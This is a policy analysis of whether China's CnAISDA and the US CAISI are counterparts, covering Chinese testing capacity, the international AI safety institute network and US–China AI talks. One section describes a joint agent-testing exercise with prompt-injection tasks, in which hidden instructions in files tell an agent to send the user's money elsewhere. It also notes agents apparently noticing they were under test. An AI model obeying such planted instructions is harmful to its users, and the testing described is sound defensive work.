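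Proposals for stronger testing also come from people close to the regulator. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led their report for the World Internet Conference, an organization with close ties to the Cyberspace Administration, according to *AI Safety in China*. They recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and set thresholds in advance, where harm could be fast, widespread and hard to reverse. CAICT staff and several large Chinese AI companies contributed to the report. It states that it does not represent any country's position, so it is better read as a guide to what officials may consider than to what the law will require.

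The Chinese state could add these tests to its existing assessments, since companies already have to file before they launch. It would still need people who can judge the results, and those with that experience work mainly at the research institutes. A company that declines the institutes' tests faces no known penalty.

### What outsiders cannot see

No Chinese institute is known to have announced a pre-deployment testing agreement like CAISI's, though some may have informal access to models before release. The compulsory assessment also takes place before a service launches, but it is unclear whether officials ever run their own tests at that stage or only review what the company submits.

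Several Chinese developers signed the voluntary commitments that frontier AI companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which included testing models before release. AI Frontiers found in autumn 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though compliance among other signatories was also patchy. A company may have tested its models without publishing the results, in which case outsiders cannot tell.

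Some developers work with outside specialists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) has five authors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. This collaboration suggests that Concordia AI may know more about Z.ai's safety practices than is public. However, writing a framework together does not require Z.ai to share an unreleased model, and a close working relationship could make it harder for Concordia AI to judge the company independently.

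Classified testing is the largest unknown. The police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center both have vice-chairs in Zhou's group, which strongly suggests that they are interested in the subject. They may have tested frontier models for cyberattack or weapons capabilities and kept the results secret, as American agencies do with some of theirs. Based on the public evidence, it is equally possible that they have done little.

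Even published work is easy to miss. In 2025 *Abandoned?*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks. Ding, a political scientist who reads Chinese sources closely, concluded that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk and now dealt largely with false output. He later corrected himself because he had overlooked the tests of coding models. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, also found the quality and nature of some Chinese evaluations unclear. Foreign observers are therefore more likely to underestimate China's testing capacity than to overestimate it, at least in the number of tests.

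## Why is China outside the international network of AI safety institutes?

The founding members did not invite China to the Network's first meeting in November 2024, when China had no national AI safety institute. CnAISDA appeared three months later, but the Network's membership has not changed since. There seems to be no public record of China applying to join or being turned down.

### How the Network formed

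The Network began with a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed it, but China did not, according to Landi's *Safety institutes to form ‘international network’ to boost AI research and tests* (2024). The signatories wanted to speed up the science of AI safety and make their institutes' work compatible. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that they set no specific goals and no rules for leadership or voting.

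The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), dated 21 November in San Francisco, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took part only through the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed. The United States was the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the first areas of work as the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models and risk assessment for advanced systems.

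The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had no application process. Shortly before its launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or how to make decisions. They saw the Network more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body itself. According to CSIS, members decided by consensus by default and could opt in to particular projects. The members do not seem to have published admission rules since then. If they still work by consensus, the United States or any other member could block a newcomer.

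The Network changed its name after a dispute. At a general meeting in 2025, the United States and Britain wanted to replace the word "safety", which both had dropped from the names of their own institutes. Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, and the members postponed the decision. In San Diego that December, they chose the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as Network Coordinator.

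The network's purpose narrowed along with its name, from cooperation on AI safety in the 2024 mission statement to a focus on how to measure what advanced AI can do. Early in 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST announced for the US in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published that month, uses the new name and lists the same ten members as in 2024.

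### The record of China's absence

China's partial inclusion began before the Network existed. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, China signed a declaration that supported an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Its officials attended both days but, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, the hosts did not invite them to a meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

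Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement that founded the Network. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to. Elmgren and Guest reported that China was not invited to the Network's San Francisco meetings six months later. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, had said in September that officials were still working out which scientists might come. Individual Chinese experts did join some of the meetings, according to DigiChina, but China's government was not represented.

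China's lack of an institute probably mattered, but it was not a formal obstacle. Kenya and Australia had no institute in November 2024 either, and both received invitations. India announced an institute in January 2025 but was still not on the member list in July 2026, so announcing one does not guarantee membership. The Network has admitted no new members since its launch, so China's continued absence may be partly because the group has not tried to grow.

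China had its own reasons to hold back, including rivalry among its institutions. Elmgren and Guest suggested that Beijing may also have disliked copying a model that Britain and the United States had created. China also risked embarrassment if it set up an institute to join a Western-led network and was then refused. DigiChina heard similar speculation, along with the theory that the organizers had wanted only "like-minded" partners, and concluded that the true explanation was unclear.

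These explanations can all be true. If Chinese officials expected a refusal, they had little reason to apply, and the Americans never had to refuse them publicly. "Exclusion" is a fair word for the first meeting, to which the hosts chose not to invite China. The word is too strong for the period since February 2025, because nobody outside knows whether CnAISDA or the Chinese government has privately asked about joining.

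### The joint testing exercises

Most concretely, China has missed three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, and two more exercises followed in February and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role and found no later published exercise. It also found that the United States did not take part in the third.

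The second exercise tested models' safeguards in ten languages and had a separate strand on cybersecurity. Singapore ran all the language tests on its own platform, wrote the guide for the people judging the answers, and led the analysis. Other members handled particular languages. Kenya, for example, judged and analyzed the Kiswahili answers, some of which gave partial instructions for something harmful despite a disclaimer. The report on the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on both Mandarin and Cantonese, though no institution from mainland China took part.

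The third exercise moved from testing chat to testing agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore-led strand in detail from beginning to end.

The team first collected tasks from public benchmarks and rewrote many so that an agent had to do something instead of explaining it. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The team also wrote simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment function, so that a harmful action would have no effect outside the test. Members then translated 156 tasks and 132 tools into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, for a total of nine languages including English.

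The tasks were of three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
- The user asks for something harmless but unclear, such as sending a document to a person whose name matches several contacts. The agent passes if it completes the task safely or asks for clarification.

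Singapore ran two models through these tasks on Moonshot, its testing software, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One was a large closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model. The report does not name either. Two other models then judged each agent's whole record, including its reasoning and tool use, as did human annotators from the member institutes.

The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, averaging about 23%. In the previous exercise, which used conversations, pass rates had reached about 99% in some categories. Seah and colleagues take the drop as a sign that agents are harder to keep safe than chatbots, but warn that the two exercises used different models and topics.

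These pass rates reflect both safety and competence, so I would not read them as the share of tasks on which the agents behaved safely. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of execution errors.

Two models judged the agents. One disagreed with the human annotators' pass or fail verdicts on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judging models were usually more lenient than the annotators because they missed details, such as an agent starting a harmful task before pausing to ask a question. In Mandarin, both models were stricter.

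### What the exercises showed about comparing results

Singapore did all the main runs in the fraud and leakage strand, so the results cannot show how much two institutes would differ if each ran the same test. Each combination of model and language had only one run, so small gaps could be due to chance alone. A difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

France and South Korea ran variations. France used a different model on its own computers and changed the instructions to the judging model. South Korea varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect across five runs at each setting. It also found that larger models generally passed more often, with one unexplained exception. These results help identify which settings matter, but they do not replicate Singapore's results.

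The cybersecurity strand came closer to a real comparison. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran its tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The report on the exercise includes separate analyses of changes in the prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which the agents worked. Both prompt changes and bugs can affect a score even when the model stays the same.

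Much of the disagreement in the other strand came from the human annotators. One annotator could see harm in a record where another saw none. Some marked doubtful cases as a pass or a fail, while others left them out. The members had not agreed in advance on questions such as whether it was acceptable to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test starts.

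Translation errors could make an agent appear less capable than it was. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the tool failed. Some simulated tools also worked differently from the real ones. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept GitHub's usual search commands, so agents that knew GitHub used the tool incorrectly. At least seven times in English, an agent seemed to notice that it was in a simulation.

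The Network's 2026 guidance deals with some of these problems. UK AISI reports that it covers how to choose benchmarks, keep model settings and scoring rules comparable, decide what to log, and find common bugs. It also covers capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools until a model performs as well as it can.

Membership did not guarantee that an institute would learn to run such tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that the leaders of each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. A Chinese institution that joined on the same terms might have spent its time translating and annotating, unless it had asked for a larger role.

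### Arguments about letting China in

Security is the main worry. Institutes that test models may learn how a system is built or how to bring out its hidden abilities, and a rival could use that knowledge to build better AI. Companies might also share less with an institute whose findings went to Beijing. Adan, Guest and Araujo took these risks seriously. But they also advised members not to share unreleased models across the Network at all, because some members had weaker cybersecurity and companies preferred to deal with one government at a time. They thought methods for testing national-security risks might best be kept among countries that already share intelligence.

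Under that advice, a seat would not give China the most sensitive material, because most current members would not receive it. The published exercises support this, since the fraud and leakage strand relied mainly on public benchmarks. Some risk would remain, because testers talk at meetings and share useful tricks informally.

A second objection, which opponents raised before the Bletchley summit, is that China cannot be trusted to keep its word. One opponent, quoted by the opinion site MR Online, saw no reason to expect China to respect what the summit agreed, given its attitude to international law. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

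I think the objection is weaker for the Network than for a treaty, because the members have made each other few promises that could be broken, and much of their work is on methods that others can check by running them. Trust would matter more if a Chinese institute reported results on a model that nobody else could test.

The Network's original purpose is a harder obstacle. CSIS welcomed it in 2024 partly as a way to extend American leadership in AI governance, and noted that its safety practices would mostly affect American companies. From that point of view, a Chinese member would be a competitor for influence. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), an opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper, also treats global norms as important, but concludes that a country so central to AI should help write them. CAISI has instructions to secure American dominance of international standards,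 which suggests that Washington has not accepted this view.

CAISI and UK AISI have already tested Chinese open-weight models without China's help. Access to Chinese models is usually the first argument for admitting China, but the gap in coverage is smaller than it looks and consists mainly of unreleased and closed models. The Network has no arrangement for sharing such models even among its current members.

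Developing common methods is a better reason to include China. Chinese testers can read the Network's guidance, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk report already cited Britain's testing software. But they have no say in methodological choices, such as when an agent's partial compliance counts as a failure, and the exercises show that test results depend heavily on those choices. China's absence may also hurt the members, since a mainland institution might have helped explain why the automated judges were unusually strict in Mandarin.

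Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a compromise with three levels of membership. Core members would vote and have access to all shared resources. Associate members would join working groups without a vote, and observers would contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate member, or the Network could admit individual scientists and institutions, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as observers. Any damage from a short project that went badly would be limited to that project.

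This seems workable for the testers, and it would avoid the question of whether CnAISDA can speak for its members. It may appeal less to Beijing, because a government that worried about being refused might also resent a place without a vote. The proposal acknowledged that formal ranks could disappoint some countries. The Network does not appear to have adopted it.

### China's other routes

Chinese institutions can deal with individual members of the network without joining it. Elmgren and Guest reported that Beijing-AISI hosted UK AISI for a meeting in October 2024, a month before the network's launch in San Francisco. This suggests that Britain, at least, considered technical contact with China acceptable. No joint test is known to have resulted from the meeting.

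China says it wants the United Nations to play the main role in AI governance. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this position in September 2026 and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Two months earlier, a center at Fudan University in Shanghai became a founding member of a UN-promoted network for building AI skills and capacity, as Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reported. That network is meant to help developing countries train people and use AI, so it is not a substitute for a group that tests models.

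The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's most ambitious alternative. Premier Li Qiang proposed such a body in July 2025. A year later, countries including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan signed its founding agreement, according to KBC. The organization aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, KBC reports.

Not all commentators see it as a rival to the Network. In the Associated Press' *China’s Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, called it China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system, neither of which involves testing frontier models.

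A country can apparently belong to both groups. Kenya is one of the Network's ten members, and AI Central's newsletter *China Plants The Flag* (2026) also lists it among the signatories of China's new organization, along with Brazil and Malaysia. The newsletter reports that no major Western democracy joined. If it is right about Kenya, that country could share methods between the two groups.

As of autumn 2026, there was no public sign that China had moved to join the Network or that the members had offered it observer status. The year's clearest step toward contact was an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, after Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance.

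## Do the US–China government talks give either body a role?

The public record up to 20 November 2026 shows no role for either body. The Treasury speaks for the United States in the talks, and the commerce and foreign ministries speak for China. Neither the governments' statements nor press reports on the talks appear to name CAISI, CnAISDA or any of CnAISDA's founding members as a participant. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he expects the two sides to discuss how to test models.

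### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The same year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Trump and Xi took up the subject again at their Beijing summit in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent described a "protocol" intended mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That aim depends more on how well companies guard their models than on how anyone tests them. DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels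 as uncertain.

Before Xi's return visit in September, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called an American executive's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But officials from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States just before the visit. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

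Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting that year.

### The two September texts

The White House published its account of the September agreement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
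|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A two-way channel for SI incidents | A two-way channel for AI incidents |

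Neither text mentions testing, evaluation or any technical body. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the September talks as the first.

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese statements have continued to use "AI". Under Trump's executive order the two terms cover the same technology, so the disagreement need not affect what the officials discuss.

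A bigger problem is that neither government has publicly defined an incident. No system yet exists that is "superintelligent" in the research sense, so nothing would qualify as an SI incident under that meaning. Any chatbot error, on the other hand, could count as an AI incident. The officials presumably mean something in between. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

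CAISI might hear early about the kind of event the channel is for, because American developers are asked to report control incidents to CAISI and an NSA center under the October incident guidance. The new Super Intelligence Force is reportedly collecting incident reports too. Neither government has publicly connected any of these reports to the channel, and CnAISDA has no known role in incident reporting in China.

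### Who leads the talks

Bessent leads the American side. He described himself to a House committee as "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. His department also runs the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has been more visible in restricting China's access to technology. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Commerce tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, says Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chip restrictions but has since played them down. CAISI's experts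 could still join a Treasury-led delegation, but there is no public sign that anyone has asked them.

China's lead agency is harder to identify. The commerce ministry announced the September talks and called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Since then, the foreign ministry has provided much of the public comment on the dialogue. On 28 September, Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The published accounts do not name the head of a Chinese AI delegation.

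Neither ministry is known to supervise CnAISDA or its members. CAICT and CCID belong to the industry ministry, which does not appear in the accounts of the talks.

The closest thing to a link is Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution for years. In May he told the news agency AFP that the new dialogue might be broader than the 2024 talks, and that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The governments may have read his advice, but he spoke as an outside analyst, and his comments do not show that Tsinghua, let alone CnAISDA, has a seat at the talks.

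### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. Two days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean their meeting. If so, the exchange was a small part of an hour in which the leaders also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran.

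Officials may also have held a separate session, but neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions one. By comparison, China's commerce ministry gave the date and format of the first meeting of the Board of Trade, another product of the year's summits. The board met by video on 13 November, and its agricultural working group planned to hold its first meeting soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue has no comparable public record of a date, a delegation or a working group, though officials could have met privately or later in the month.

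### Bessent's statement on testing

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, which quotes his prepared remarks, reports that the exchange would also cover how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the same passage.

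This went further than the "protocol" of May. Bessent had also named uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects for the talks. Evaluators in both countries already test for some of these dangers. But "expect" is one side's forecast. Neither the Chinese statement of September nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions testing, so it is not clear that Beijing has agreed to discuss it.

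In an exchange of best practices, the two sides discuss methods. The American side could explain, for example, why it helps to test a version of a model with its safeguards removed, and the Chinese side could explain how a company assesses a service and files it with the regulator before launch. Neither side has to share models, test questions or scores with the other, and each government can decide afterwards whether to change its own testing.

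In joint testing, the two sides would run agreed tasks under agreed rules and compare the results. This is harder to arrange than a conversation, but it exposes disagreements that a conversation can miss. An American and a Chinese official might each say that their testers check models for cyber risks, without noticing that CAISI's and CAICT's tests seem to measure different things. The members of the international network found some of their disagreements only when their annotators judged the same records differently.

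A conversation would still be useful. Neither country publishes much about how it tests models before release, so each could learn something from even a general description of the other's methods. A conversation is also less likely than a joint test to reveal dangerous material or a company's secrets.

The people who give such a description need to know the work. They could come from CAISI or the security agencies on the American side, and from the research institutes or the regulator on the Chinese side. Bessent is not reported to have named anyone.

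### What Xi and Trump left room for

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua. At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology but also said its harmful elements needed careful management, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

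Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. They do differ, but less than the title suggests, because Xi was asking for coordination between two countries while Trump was rejecting global rules. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though EconoTimes notes that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

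Trump's position allows for technical work that does not lead to rules. His officials could hold briefings with Chinese testers, or even compare scores, without regulating anyone. They would probably refuse a common standard that a model had to meet before release. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Xi's stated position would allow a larger role for the two bodies. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and a common test method could be a first step towards them. That prospect may make American officials more cautious, given CAISI's mandate on standards. Human control of AI is a more promising subject, because both governments have now raised it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs related tests.

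The most specific AI agreement reported from Shenzhen was about military use. Bessent said on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, though Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the new agreement. It would give model testers little to do, because an evaluation cannot show whether a commander kept a person in the decision. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories' best defense was to keep their lead.

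Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider US–China relationship. Either government could propose a role for its testers in that plan.

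## Are the two bodies counterparts?

Whether CAISI and CnAISDA are counterparts depends on what the two governments want them to do. They come closest to matching as representatives of their countries abroad. Only CAISI tests models, and neither body can commit its government to a course of action.

### Representing, testing and committing

CnAISDA's website, which DigiChina quoted at the time of the launch, described its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world". CAISI also represents its country abroad, but it has instructions to resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards. CnAISDA called for shared safety standards in its launch document, so the two would have quite different goals in a meeting.

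The two bodies have also had few places to meet. China is outside the Network, and the Treasury represents the United States in the government talks. Still, Singer and colleagues argue that CnAISDA could be useful even if it adds no capacity, because foreigners would know whom to contact first. They also read its creation as a sign that China will discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, the venue it usually chooses.

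On testing, CnAISDA could at most introduce an American evaluator to one of its members. There is no sign that it could tell the member what to test or require it to share the results.

Neither body has much power to make commitments. CAISI can make promises about its own work, and according to Transformer, it has a memorandum of understanding with UK AISI on sharing research and model testing. It cannot promise that an American company will submit a model or that the White House will act on a result. CnAISDA is not known to have signed even a research agreement with a foreign institute.

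Being able to commit a government is a demanding standard, since few safety institutes could do so. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. Transformer reports that it gains influence through its chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, and through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

### The two bodies compared

The table gives the public record as of late November 2026, except where it states an earlier date.

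| | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Unit of NIST, with no statute of its own | Network of eight institutions; legal status unknown |
| Mandate | Six tasks set by the Commerce Department | Describes itself as China's representative; no official mandate known |
| Loss of control | Not named in the mandate | Named as a research topic at its 2026 event |
| Staff | Number unknown; under a third of UK AISI's in July 2026 | None of its own, as of autumn 2025 |
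| Budget | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026, plus a loan | None of its own, as of autumn 2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with American developers; open weights | No agreements known |
| Own testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | None known |
| Compulsory power | None | None known |
| Publication | Halt ordered in June 2026; two reports on Chinese models in July | Proposals and accounts of events; no known test results |

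The two bodies are most alike in that neither can compel cooperation. CAISI relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and CnAISDA relies on its members to do the same. But if a company stopped cooperating, CAISI could still test open-weight models with its own staff, whereas CnAISDA could do very little without its members.

Loss of control is an awkward subject for both bodies. CnAISDA's leaders speak about it freely, but the association would have to ask the Shanghai AI Laboratory or another institution to run the tests. CAISI has people who could run them, but its instructions are to focus on "demonstrable" risks, so it would probably need permission if the two governments chose human control of AI as a first topic.

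CAISI's funding appears in congressional and agency documents, so a large hidden budget is unlikely. CnAISDA could have unpublished support, so the lack of any known funding is weaker evidence that it has none than it would be for CAISI.

### What others have concluded

Published opinions differ on whether CnAISDA is China's equivalent of the American center, largely because the writers interpret the question differently.

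CnAISDA's backers presented it in Paris as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, and some outsiders have accepted the label. In August 2025 IAPS added a note to its 2024 paper calling CnAISDA China's "official AISI counterpart". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, calls it "China's own AI safety institute" in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects evidence of Chinese willingness to cooperate. The memo dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months after the launch. It cites as evidence a line from CnAISDA's website and warnings from CnAISDA's leading scientists. This suggests that serious people speak for CnAISDA, but doesn't show whether CnAISDA can test anything.

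Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call CnAISDA China's "self-described counterpart" but think it mainly represents China abroad, because it lacks domestic functions and was launched at a foreign summit. In a later article for AI Frontiers, they called it an "authoritative formal channel" for engaging China, but an uncertain opportunity. Their judgment fits the public record best, and CnAISDA's activities since then have given little reason to change it.

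IAPS's original paper, published before CnAISDA existed, divided an institute's work into functions and proposed Chinese counterparts for them. It recommended CAICT for evaluations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for evaluations and technical research, and the standards committee TC260 for standards. It suggested BAAI, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai laboratory for international cooperation. CnAISDA has since given the institutions that work on international cooperation a common name, but it has not brought the other functions together. IAPS's approach is still the most practical for a foreign tester, though its list predates the Shanghai laboratory's frontier risk report and Beijing-AISI's benchmark.

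Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, most firmly rejected the idea of a Chinese counterpart in October 2026. In their Project Syndicate commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, they argue that China has no equivalent of the American center, by which they mean a specialized, central AI safety body with a specific mandate. They do not mention CnAISDA.

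Lee and Hedlin's main reason is that different institutions hold the authority and the expertise. Several ministries and regulators share oversight of AI companies, but some government agencies lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models, inspect its internal logs or order changes. Lee and Hedlin want the Cyberspace Administration to set safety expectations while technical bodies develop and check the tests.

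"Private" poorly describes the best-known Chinese testers, since CAICT belongs to a ministry and the government backs the Shanghai laboratory. But Lee and Hedlin are right that such institutes have no known power over companies. Their comparison also overstates how complete the American side is. CAISI cannot demand a model or inspect a company's logs either, and, as they note, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Both countries have separated expertise from authority, but the United States, unlike China, has put much of its civilian expertise in one office with a written list of tasks.

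Two translations of the commentary differ on whether China's regulator has made AI safety measures mandatory. The Spanish version says the Cyberspace Administration has recently *required* safety testing and safeguards against loss of control. In Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version, the regulator only *called for* them. The Slovenian wording fits the other evidence better, because none of the known Chinese rules clearly makes companies test for loss of control. The Slovenian version also omits the comparison with the American center and makes the narrower, more defensible claim that China has not set up a specialized, central body.

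### Can a network be a counterpart?

Geopolitechs rejected comparing CnAISDA with foreign institutes partly because CnAISDA is a loose network. But the Canadian and French institutes also combine existing organizations, so by that reasoning they would not be proper institutes either.

Other governments have not treated this structure as a problem. France and Canada were both founding members of the Network, and France's part in the third joint testing exercise shows that a coalition can do technical work. Canada is not known to have run a model in any of the exercises, yet it remains a member. A Chinese coalition could therefore qualify as a counterpart by the standards the Network has applied to its own members.

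However, the French and Canadian governments decided who should do the work, and no public document shows that the Chinese government gave CnAISDA or its members a comparable task. China could answer most of this objection without creating a new agency, by issuing a short official notice that names CnAISDA as the contact and, for example, CAICT as the tester.

### The US center's loss of standing

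CAISI also contributed to the mismatch by becoming a less dependable partner during 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported in July that Fall was leaving after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. The center still had no permanent leader in November.

The center's staff informally report to White House offices, probably those of Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information, says that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House to work under the two men. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to co-manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination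 with Commerce and wanted the center's leaders closer to where decisions were made. It is unclear whether the three officials have moved.

At least four people could plausibly have spoken for CAISI that autumn: Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross. Foreigners have had similar difficulty working out who speaks for CnAISDA since its launch. The planned move could make CAISI a better partner for political discussions but a worse one for technical work, because a small center would lose the daily attention of three senior people.

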